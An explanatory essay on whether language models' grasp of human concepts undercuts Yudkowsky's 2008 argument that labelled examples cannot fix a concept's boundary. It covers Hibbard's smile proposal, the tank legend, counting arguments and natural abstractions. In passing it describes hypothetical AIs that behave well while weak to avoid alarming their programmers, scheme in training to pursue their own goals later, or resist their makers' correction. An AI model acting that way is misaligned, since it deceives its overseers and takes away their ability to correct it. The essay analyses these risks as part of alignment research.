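# Does language models' grasp of human concepts undercut the 2008 argument that training examples cannot fix a concept's boundary?

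## What did the 2008 argument claim about learning from examples?

The underdetermination argument in AI safety holds that examples labelled by people do not, on their own, settle which rule a program learns from them. A program shown a thousand pictures, each marked "smile" or "not a smile", may learn to sort all of them correctly. But many different rules would sort those pictures equally well and give different answers for other pictures. An AI that behaved well on everything its makers showed it could therefore still apply "smile", or "good", disastrously to a case they never thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and wrote about how to build what he called Friendly AI, made this case at length in *Magical Categories*, a blog post of 24 August 2008.

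Large language models have reopened the question. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing; in fine-tuning, developers train it further, on far fewer examples or with rewards, to shape how it behaves. The resulting systems answer many questions about smiles, murder and goodness much as people do, and some researchers take that as a refutation of the 2008 argument. Whether it is one depends on which part of the argument they mean, because the post contains at least five claims:

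- Many different concepts fit any finite set of labelled examples.
- The learner's inductive bias settles which of those concepts it learns, and the data do not. (Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data equally well.)
- For concepts that depend on human values, the information about new kinds of case is absent from the examples.
- Good behaviour while a system is weak does not show that it has the right concept.
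- Even a perfect concept of "smile" would be a disastrous goal for a powerful system.

A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. Simple arithmetic shows that many concepts fit the data, and the claim about the perfect smile would hold even if machines learned every concept without error.

### Hibbard's proposal

Yudkowsky was arguing against a plan that Bill Hibbard proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) for people to live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. (Yudkowsky introduced the piece as peer-reviewed work, but Hibbard called it a column.) Hibbard rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous and he did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have values instead, much as animals do, and the value he chose was love for all humans.

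Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, as basic emotions. The intelligent machines would learn to repeat behaviour that made people happy and avoid behaviour that made them unhappy. Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

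Yudkowsky used the plan as his example of a technical failure, by which he meant code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. The example appeared in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he had circulated in draft two years earlier. He asked whether a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling human. He also asked whether a superintelligence with that network for its values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces.

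Hibbard read the draft and objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they can also build recognisers that are more accurate than any human and "will certainly not be fooled". Yudkowsky (2006) quotes this objection in his email reply to Hibbard of 6 June. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) went on to argue that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn to tell those two apart.

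The central point of the 2008 argument is that telling two things apart is different from classifying them differently. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of an empty forest by checking whether the pixels match. A superintelligence could list every difference between a human face and a molecule-sized drawing of one and still classify both as smiles, because the concept it had learned covers both. Calling it fooled assumes that it has our concept and has misapplied it. Simple networks can learn this distinction if somebody labels some tiny smiley-faces for them, but Yudkowsky was concerned with the case that nobody had thought to label.

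### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a piece of AI folklore in which the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. In this method, called supervised learning, the program adjusts itself until its answers match labels that people have supplied. The network then sorted the other 100 photographs, which it had never seen, without error. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

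The researchers in the story held back half of their pictures to check that the network had not just memorised the answers, but the check failed because the held-back pictures shared the flaw. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. (Unfamiliar cases of this kind are "off-distribution".) The statistical guarantees that go with testing hold only if the test cases and the later cases come from the same source. Arbital's later article *Context disaster* illustrates this with barrels. Draws from one barrel give guarantees about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a second one. If the two barrels are alike, the draws can still be evidence about the second, so the lack of a guarantee does not imply a lack of evidence.

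Yudkowsky said in the post that the story "might or might not be fact", and in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he noted again that he had found no first-hand report. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting in the same volume, said that he had first heard the story more than 25 years earlier and that repeating it "hardly enlightens".

The fullest investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects versions going back to the early 1990s, and nearly every detail varies among them. The tanks are Soviet, American or plywood, and the network learns to recognize cloud, shadow, time of day or differences in film development instead of tanks. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in the earliest printed version, from 1992. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without using that word.

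The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. He wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nothing indicates that anyone ever confirmed his guess. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at the time, and Kanal later recalled that it went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. So the failure in the story probably never happened.

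The problem described in the tank story does occur, though less dramatically. The same investigation cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained image recognisers on one public collection of pictures and tested them on another. The accuracy of a car recogniser fell sharply, from 57% to 36%, but the recogniser had clearly learned something about cars. The tank story is best read as an illustration of what can go wrong, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

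The Dreyfuses had drawn a deeper lesson from it than the need for careful photography. They wrote that one could just as well say the network had been using a different definition all along, and the new photographs had only revealed it. They thought a network would share our sense of which generalisations are appropriate only if it shared much of what makes a human brain the way it is.

### Counting the concepts that fit

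Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by counting the possible concepts. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes some things and excludes others, so it amounts to a list of the things it includes. There are therefore as many possible concepts as possible lists.

Suppose a program describes each object by three yes/no attributes: whether it has an upturned mouth, is alive, and is bigger than a hand. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. Each kind can be in or out of a given concept, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. Someone then labels five of the eight kinds as smiles or non-smiles.

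| Object | Upturned mouth | Alive | Bigger than a hand | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman | yes | yes | yes | smile |
| Frowning man | no | yes | yes | not a smile |
| Boat | no | no | yes | not a smile |
| Mouse | no | yes | no | not a smile |
| Pebble | no | no | no | not a smile |
| Smiling statue | yes | no | yes | none |
| Thumb-sized smiling creature | yes | yes | no | none |
| Molecular smiley-face | yes | no | no | none |

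Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so five labels reduce the 256 concepts to 8. These eight agree on everything in the top five rows and disagree in every possible way about the bottom three. Four of them count the molecular smiley-face as a smile, so a program that gave all eight equal weight could do no better than a coin toss on that case. More data does not improve the odds. If the statue and the thumb-sized creature are labelled too, two concepts remain, and they still disagree about the molecular smiley-face.

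To learn a concept, the program therefore has to favour some concepts over others before it sees the data. It might favour the shortest rule that fits, here "anything with an upturned mouth", which includes the molecular smiley-face. Or it might favour the narrowest rule, "alive, bigger than a hand, with an upturned mouth", which excludes the smiley-face. Both rules fit the five labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on the program's prior preference, called its inductive bias.

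Yudkowsky had laid out the mathematics in an earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, using Tom Mitchell's textbook example about good days for tennis. Four weather attributes give 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. Mitchell's learner considers only rules that either require one value of each attribute or ignore it, which leaves 109 concepts. With forty yes/no attributes, a learner restricted in this way could find the right rule in about 64 examples if each example halved the remaining possibilities, whereas an unrestricted learner would need to see every possible example, more than a trillion of them. But the tennis learner cannot express "sunny or warm", so if that is the true rule, no amount of data will lead the learner to it. The evidence excludes almost nothing compared with the concepts a learner excludes in advance, and Yudkowsky concluded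 that learning "is nearly all inductive bias".

*Magical Categories* applies this to pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of that number, and a vast number of them would still fit any collection of photographs we could gather. An image of a tank also has no 65,537th bit marking it as a positive example. It is positive only relative to some concept, which the learner doesn't yet have.

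The arithmetic is not in serious doubt, but it shows only that any successful learner must rely mostly on something besides the examples. A child who learns the word "smile" faces the same number of possibilities and still learns it very well. The arithmetic does not show that a machine's bias will differ from a human's. Yudkowsky wrote only that the bias "may not match what the user has in mind", and whether it does is an empirical question about particular learners.

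### Smiles, molecules and life support

Yudkowsky then imagines an AI trained on Dataset 1, in which three smiles are marked positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are marked negative. The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets Dataset 2, which contains eleven unlabelled items. Five are familiar (two more frowns, two more cats and one more smile), and six are new (two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley-faces).

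A human reader wants only the new smile in the positive class. Another classification also includes the two molecular smiley-faces. Both of these, and every other way of sorting the eleven new items, agree perfectly with Dataset 1. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways in total, and each fits many concepts that would differ on some twelfth item.

Yudkowsky argued that the classification an AI chooses depends on how it performs induction. Whether that classification is correct is a separate question that depends on the preferences of the person asking, and the answer is not a property of any dataset.

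For some concepts, the dependence on preferences hardly matters. People who want quite different things can agree on which photographs show a boat. Yudkowsky thought it mattered for "smile" in Hibbard's proposal. Most people would say at once that a molecular smiley-face does not count, but he thought they were drawing on more than their knowledge of smiles. They also know that they don't want the AI to cover the galaxy in tiny faces. If the same people were sorting artworks, they would say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling. He called this kind of category an unnatural category, one whose boundary "depends sensitively on your complicated values". People don't notice that they are using their values to draw the boundary, so it looks simple to them, and Yudkowsky thought this was why Hibbard underestimated how much a machine would have to learn.

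Yudkowsky took this further with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. He imagined an AI that had learned "living" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece, and asked if it could work out from them whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, still breathing but with a brain that was, as he put it, "half fluid". The considerations that trouble people about such a case therefore did not affect how anyone labelled the pictures. Yudkowsky wrote that they "cast no shadow" on the data, so no method of induction could recover them from it.

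This claim is stronger than the one about counting. A learner with suitable biases could infer the right concept from the five labels in the table above. But Yudkowsky held that the labels contain no answer to the Schiavo case, because the people who wrote them had not yet settled the question themselves. They would have to debate it, and might change the concept in the process.

The claim's reach depends heavily on the training data. It is convincing for photographs marked "living" or "dead", but much less obviously true of text that includcourt rulings, medical ethics and decades of argument about brain death, which is roughly what language models are trained on in pretraining. Such text does contain evidence of the relevant considerations, at least for dilemmas that people have already written about. For a dilemma no one has yet faced, the text may still contain the general values people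 would argue from, though not the outcome of the argument. Yudkowsky expected such new dilemmas to be the common case, because people have imagined so few of the borderline cases that a powerful technology could create.

### What changes when the system becomes powerful

The tank network failed because somebody moved it from one set of photographs to another, whereas in the smile scenario the AI's own growth causes the shift. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, say by solving problems they give it. Every smile it encounters in this period is a real one on a human face, so its behaviour is the same whether it has learned the intended concept or "anything with an upturned mouth". The difference shows only once the AI can manufacture molecular smiley-faces. By then, Yudkowsky told Hibbard, the programmers' frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny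 smiling faces. He adds in his book chapter that an AI cleverer than its makers may resist their attempts to correct it.

A reader's comment under the 2008 post suggested another reason a weak AI might behave well. If the AI could foresee its later opportunities, it would have reason to do so deliberately, to avoid alarming the programmers. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI needs no such foresight, because it has not yet had the chance to do anything else.

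In his commentary, Allen complained that Yudkowsky asks the reader to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how it came about, whereas real engineering modifies earlier designs through cycles of testing and refinement. If machines become powerful in stages, developers will meet some of the troublesome cases while they can still correct them. That makes the scenario less stark, but a machine's good behavior so far still doesn't show that it has the right concept, because each new stage may give it options it did not have before.

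Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky supposed for the sake of argument that the training succeeds completely, so that the AI's concept covers every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. The AI still behaves well while it is weak, but once it has its own nanotechnology, it will "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. This happens because Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and smiles were only a sign of that. Readers still dispute whether the post as a whole was about what a machine understands or what it pursues, but this passage assumes that the machine understands the concept.

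The passage relies on Yudkowsky's assumption that the classifier is connected to an expected utility maximiser, a system that always picks the action it expects to score highest. Hibbard saw part of the danger, since he warned against reducing values to a single number. In 2004 he also revised his proposal so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem, because the machine would mass-produce whatever its concepts counted as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!", and the programmer could be saying it about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

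## Why would a learner settle on human concepts when so many others fit the data?

The 2008 argument established that a learner needs some preference among the concepts that fit its examples, but left open whether a machine's preferences would resemble ours. They might do so partly because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and many human concepts are fairly simple. The world may also lead very different learners to the same concepts. A language model can learn human concepts more directly, from text in which people have applied, disputed and explained them. Each of these explanations could hold without the others, and they lead to different expectations about cases nobody has met before.

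### A preference for simple rules

Large neural networks usually do well on new examples of the kind they trained on, even though they have far more adjustable numbers, or weights, than they need to memorise their training examples. Statisticians used to expect such models to overfit, which means matching the training examples exactly and doing badly on everything else. The usual illustration is that infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and almost all of them swing wildly in between.

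Part of the explanation is that many different settings of the weights make a network compute the same function, that is, give the same answer to every possible input. Simple functions have far more of these settings than complicated ones. If an engineer sets the weights at random, the network will probably compute something simple before it has seen any data. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, studied this preference in networks whose inputs are yes/no attributes, like those in the smile example. The result is a bound:

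P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of f. The number a depends on how widely the engineer spreads the initial weights.

Suppose the bound is close to the true value and a = 1. A function with a 10-bit description is then about a million (2^20) times as likely as one with a 30-bit description. But there are also about a million times as many 30-bit descriptions, so the two groups have about the same total probability. If a = 0.5, one simple function is about 1,000 times as likely as one complicated function, but the complicated functions together are about 1,000 times as likely as the simple ones together. Mingard calls networks with a < 1 chaotic, and they generalise poorly. So a bad choice of initial weights can undermine the preference for simplicity.

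Training then favours the functions that fit the examples. In very wide networks, according to Mingard, the usual training methods approximate Bayesian inference, which leaves the relative odds of those functions unchanged. The approximation breaks down when networks learn new internal features, so the results don't automatically apply to large language models. In a related 2023 article, Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis described the general tendency as an "inbuilt Occam's razor".

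The tennis learner could not represent most concepts, including "sunny or warm", so it could never learn them. Wilson (2025), in the position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a soft bias instead. The learner can represent almost any rule but favors simpler ones that fit the data, and with enough data it can still learn a complicated rule if the truth is complicated. Wilson argues that this bias isn't unique to neural networks, since engineers can build it into many other kinds of model.

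A soft preference for simplicity makes learning possible, but it can also make the wrong answer more likely. In the smile example, eight concepts fit the five labels, and half of them count the molecular smiley-face as a smile. Suppose a learner divides each concept's weight by four for every condition in the concept's shortest statement. The simplest concept that fits is the one Yudkowsky feared, "has an upturned mouth", which needs one condition. "Has an upturned mouth and is alive" needs two, and the concept most people would want needs at least that many. Weighting all eight concepts this way gives a probability of about 64% that the molecular smiley-face is a smile, up from 50% under equal weighting.

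What counts as simple also matters. Computer scientists use "parity" for the rule "an odd number of the attributes are present", which takes one short sentence in English. In Mingard's toy model, a rule's complexity is its length when written as a list of alternatives ("A and not B, or B and not A"), and parity for ten attributes needs 512 alternatives. The toy networks learn rules with short lists and fail on rules with long ones, so parity is hard for them although people can state it easily. A concept that seems simple to us may be complicated for a network, and some regularity that we would never notice may be simple for it.

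### The dispute over counting

Critics of the 2008 post have focused on its arithmetic, which they treat as a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) says that such arguments start from a space containing many more Xs than Ys and conclude that, without some strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, commented under the post about sixteen years later that its counting arguments were "evidently, wrong—or at least irrelevant". He thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases.

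Turner's comment took up the post's chess example. Yudkowsky had asked sarcastically why nobody programs a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, and noted that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that easy. By the 2020s something close to this worked. Networks trained on records of games can play chess, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, now uses a network trained on board positions. The reader who pointed this out thought it did not affect the post's argument, but Turner thought it counted against the main point. These programs are good evidence that learning from examples can achieve far more than Yudkowsky's joke implied. But the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, so chess is a poor test of whether examples can teach concepts whose boundaries depend on human values.

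Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a later argument of the same form. The AI researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, meaning to behave well in training so that it can pursue its own ends later. He added that only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well without scheming, so in that sense schemers outnumber non-schemers among the systems that score well.

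Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more overfitting networks, and by the same reasoning training should almost always produce one. They applied this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 problems right, and the share of them that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet real networks do learn to add.

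Ordinary training strongly favours functions that generalise, even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set. Goldstein's team found many settings of the weights with nearly perfect training scores and test scores close to chance. These settings often lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test.

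This refutes the idea that all functions are equally likely, but Yudkowsky never held that idea. His point was about inductive bias, and the addition network illustrates it well. The success of networks on new examples does count against any suggestion that their biases are bound to be useless or bizarre, an impression many readers took from the size of the numbers.

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count programs or settings of weights, not functions. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay explained why counting programs favours simple rules and doesn't predict overfitting. If a 30-bit program needs only 10 bits to specify its rule, the other 20 can take any value, so about a million programs implement that rule. Only one program implements a rule that uses all 30 bits. Turner accepts that settings of weights are a better thing to count, but points out that nobody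 can yet say how many of them lead to scheming. Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how probable each candidate is. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, most guesses about its bias are wrong, but that is no reason to doubt that the bias is close to 0.6.

The parody also tests networks mostly on problems like those they were trained on. Belrose and Pope mention findings by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test set looks fairly different. Yudkowsky was concerned with cases much further from the training data, and Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

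Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and it kept going right when the researchers moved the coin. Going right was a simpler fit than seeking the coin. But when the researchers put the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to seek it. An enormous number of stranger rules would still have fitted those levels, and the program learned none of them. The failure supports Yudkowsky's claim that the simplest fit need not be the intended one, but the fix was easy, which supports his critics. The researchers could make that fix only because they knew which two rules to tell apart.

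Zack Davis, a writer on AI who has followed Yudkowsky's work for years, raises a related objection. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training might be chaotic, so that running the same procedure twice would produce AIs with different preferences. Davis thinks this was a reasonable guess in 2006 but that later evidence is against it. He cites Draxler and colleagues (2018), who found that the weights of one trained network can be changed gradually into those of another without the network performing badly in between. He also cites Moschella and colleagues (2022), who found that networks trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one network can use another's without further training. On this view, the result of training depends on the data and the design in ways that researchers can study.

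Davis still sees a danger, which is that we do not know which data would produce the behaviour we want. But he says that anyone who appeals to the number of possible AIs must still explain why the *simplest* one would be harmful. His opponents answer that if we cannot choose the right data, an AI can still turn out strange to us, even if it reflects an underlying simplicity that we have missed. Image recognisers already provide examples. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that when tiny changes to a picture fool a recogniser, the cause is often a real statistical regularity that people cannot see. A network could also predictably learn the wrong concept, for example by learning to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks on every training run.

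### Concepts that the world may favour

If simplicity alone determined which concept a learner settled on, a network and a person could agree on every example and still learn different concepts, because they find different things simple. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason they might not differ, which is that many different learners converge on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. Its main proponent, the independent AI researcher John Wentworth, suggested in *Alignment by Default* (2020) that human values might be such a concept.

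The hypothesis starts from the same observation as the 2008 argument. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear it. They ask whether the world could supply the meanings that remain.

Their theory concerns latent variables, which are things a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Temperature is one example, and the bias of a coin is another. Suppose we divide a system into large parts. A latent is *natural* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

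- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the parts are independent, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part by looking at another.
- **Redundancy.** Each part on its own is enough to determine the latent, at least approximately.

The standard example is a gas in a sealed container. We can measure the temperature of the whole gas from any sizeable chunk of it. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no help in predicting the motion of those in a distant chunk.

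A biased coin makes the conditions easier to calculate. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times, without knowing its bias. If the first batch contains 600 heads, she should expect about 600 in the second. But if she already knew that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first batch would tell her nothing about the second. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. Either batch also lets her estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, so the bias is approximately redundant as well. (This is why the parts have to be large, since a single flip reveals very little.)

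Other summaries of the flips satisfy one condition but not the other. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches will usually agree on whether most flips were heads. It doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts many more heads in the second than a first batch with 510 does. A complete record of the first batch trivially mediates, since anyone who has it can learn nothing more from that batch. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

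Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between the parts must determine any latent that is redundant across them. Each part separately carries the redundant information, and the parts can share information only through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it. For the coin, the bias should therefore determine the majority result.

It does so only approximately. They calculate that if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips can't reliably show which side is favoured if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and about 6% of coins fall in that range. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority result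 to within about 0.12 bits.

The main theorem is about two agents, whom Wentworth and Lorell call Alice and Bob. Each has a model of the same environment, and the models may use quite different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be, so that anyone who knew Bob's value could work out hers. The theorem gives her this guarantee if, and only if, her latent is natural. It needs three assumptions:

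- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations in question.
- They agree on how to divide those observations into parts.
- Each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the parts.

The "only if" half holds because Bob's model might be unhelpful. He might use the complete contents of the first part as his latent, or the complete contents of the second, since both mediate. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, she must be able to recover it from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation.

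This answers one form of underdetermination. Agents with the same evidence can build different models, but wherever a natural latent exists, any model that meets the theorem's assumptions contains the information in that latent. We can't tell from the theorem how often natural latents exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from each part alone, and the parts must be independent once we know its value. Temperature roughly meets that standard. "Smiling" might come close on ordinary human faces, because we can often recognize a smile from the mouth or the eyes alone. It is much harder to say what the parts would be for "good".

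In a 2023 review, Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan objected that Wentworth's earlier theorems held only in idealised limits and did not show that a wide range of minds would learn the abstractions. The 2025 theorem deals with the first objection by allowing for approximation. On the second, Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, so a system that has to predict one part from another with limited capacity should tend to use it. That is plausible, but they don't prove it, and they say that convergence between minds was not the paper's main subject.

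The theorem also gives little protection in the kind of case Yudkowsky described. It assumes that Alice and Bob agree about a given set of observations, and it measures error as an average over them. Suppose they share a yes/no concept but disagree about one case in a million. Given Bob's verdict, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most about 0.00002 bits, far less than the tolerance in the coin example. A person and an AI could therefore meet the approximate conditions for every face on Earth and still disagree about molecular smiley-faces. That disagreement barely affects the average while such cases are rare, but it could matter a great deal if the AI had the power to make them common.

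### Agreement among networks

Even without a theorem, researchers can check whether different networks arrive at similar representations. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs and different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the reality behind the data. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work, along with engineers' success in merging separately trained networks, as evidence that convergence is common in practice. The results Davis cites on shared representations fit the same pattern.

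Critics answer that the networks may agree because they learn from similar data and have similar built-in biases. Choosing between these explanations requires a case where the true structure is known and the network has no human account of it to copy, and there are several such cases in physics.

Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2025) trained networks on orbits generated from Newton's laws. The networks predicted the next positions very accurately, but they consistently failed to use Newtonian mechanics when adapted to related tasks. The force law implied by one network's predictions combined masses and distances in a way that made no physical sense. The network had learned a shortcut that worked for the orbits it was trained on.

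Other systems have recovered the right law. Lemos and colleagues (2022) used thirty years of data on the Sun, the planets and their major moons, and obtained Newton's law of gravitation without giving the network the masses. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Fang and colleagues (2025) built less into their system, AI-Newton, which started without concepts of mass, energy or force. In 46 simulated experiments, it introduced quantities that matched mass and energy because they made its laws simpler and more general, though its designers had programmed it to look for concepts of that kind.

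So some concepts do seem to work better than others in the world, and a learner that looks for general laws across many situations can find them. But predicting accurately in one set of situations isn't enough to lead a learner to those concepts. Kang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in networks that generate video. When shown balls moving at unfamiliar speeds, the networks imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a general law of motion, and they gave more weight to its colour than to its size, speed or shape.

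This evidence comes from narrow systems, and language models train on far more varied material. But it weakens the inference from "different networks agree" to "they have found the world's own categories". Language models might instead agree with one another and with us because they have all learned from human writing. That could also explain why they have human concepts, but the explanation would have different limits.

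### Human judgments in the training text

Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that people would have to go beyond "induction on human-labeled training data" and definitions written by hand. Pretraining on text is induction, but its data are very different from photographs labeled "smile" and "not a smile". The text contains people's verdicts, their reasons, the objections they met, and the cases in which they changed their minds. A model can better predict the next sentence of a court ruling or a quarrel about manners if it has learned how the people involved draw their distinctions.

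A model could therefore learn even an unnatural category this way. Nobody could find its boundary by studying faces or bodies alone, but people's values also affect what they write. In a 2024 online exchange between Yudkowsky and Wentworth, one participant argued that anything trying to predict human behaviour efficiently will probably represent human values in some form, and might also represent the values people would arrive at after more reflection. Someone predicting the mistakes students will make on a mathematics problem does better if she knows the right answer. Similarly, a model predicting people's clumsy attempts to say what they value may do better if it has some idea of what they mean.

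Others in the exchange were doubtful. What people say they value often differs from what they choose, and perhaps neither forms a consistent set of principles that extends to very unfamiliar situations. A model could learn both patterns perfectly and still have no single answer to a new case, because people don't have one either.

People use the word "marriage" for more than one concept. After a couple gets a legal divorce and an annulment from the Catholic Church, a priest may say that they were never married, while most of their friends would say that they were. A language model can learn to predict both answers, so it learns several concepts that share a name and some knowledge of who uses which. That is more than Yudkowsky's imagined classifier had. But it raises a question the classifier did not face, which is whose concept the model will apply when nobody has said who is speaking.

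Davis thinks this way of learning has worked well so far. A developer who trains a network on text that people value doesn't need to understand the whole structure of human values first, and so can't spoil the result by forgetting to list one of them. He points to a method in which a language model, rather than a person, rates the answers of the system in training. If the rating model had picked up concepts very different from ours, it is hard to see how the method could produce usable assistants. Davis also warns that as AI systems owe more of their abilities to training by reward and less to human writing, developers run a greater risk of rewarding the wrong thing.

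Learners can check a concept against new cases more easily if it reflects natural structure than if they learned it from recorded human judgments. If two learners have both found temperature, a gas that neither has met before still has a temperature, and each can measure it. A learner that gets it wrong will make bad predictions and can correct itself. If they have both learned "murder" from human writing, a new kind of case may have no settled answer until people have argued about it. The learners can extend the reasons people gave in the past, perhaps well, but nothing in the case itself would correct them if they went wrong.

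For the same reason, agreement between models is weaker evidence for a concept of this kind. Models from several laboratories might all give the same verdict on a new medical dilemma. That would be some reason to trust the verdict if the models had each found natural structure independently, but if they all learned from much the same text, a gap in that text could affect them all.

### Electrons and human values

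In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, were probably so alien that nothing in them would translate well into human thought. His 2024 comment to Wentworth was more specific. He expected machine concepts to overlap partly with ours, and he described where the overlap would end.

He thought an AI's concepts were likely to match ours noticeably where they serve only to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. His example was "easy to understand", which depends on the mind doing the understanding. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods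 solves them. He counted human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

This broadens the 2008 idea of an unnatural category, because the boundary can now depend on any feature of the mind that draws it, not only on that mind's values.

Several people objected that a concept can depend on human minds without being hard for another kind of mind to learn. One of them imagined meeting an intelligent species from another planet. A careful observer could learn what these creatures find easy, value and consider ethical without sharing any of it. People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, but an AI could model human minds like any other part of its environment.

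Wentworth took a similar position when he replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for anything that has to predict humans, though he was not confident of it. People should therefore not rely on their intuitions about how an AI will use such a concept, and should certainly not expect it to care about human values because it can represent them. They might still be able to use the concept themselves when designing the AI.

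Wentworth also thought that much could be done without reflective concepts. The first tasks he would want to give a powerful AI are in science and engineering, and those depend mostly on the kind of concept where Yudkowsky expects good overlap. Wentworth had also come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky describes it reflectively, by asking how an AI would want a second AI to behave if it were building one and knew that it might make mistakes. But this behaviour might have a simpler description that doesn't mention anyone's inner workings. Wentworth thought it might follow from how an agent treats a goal that is only a means to something else, since the agent then has reason not to wreck the rest of the plan.

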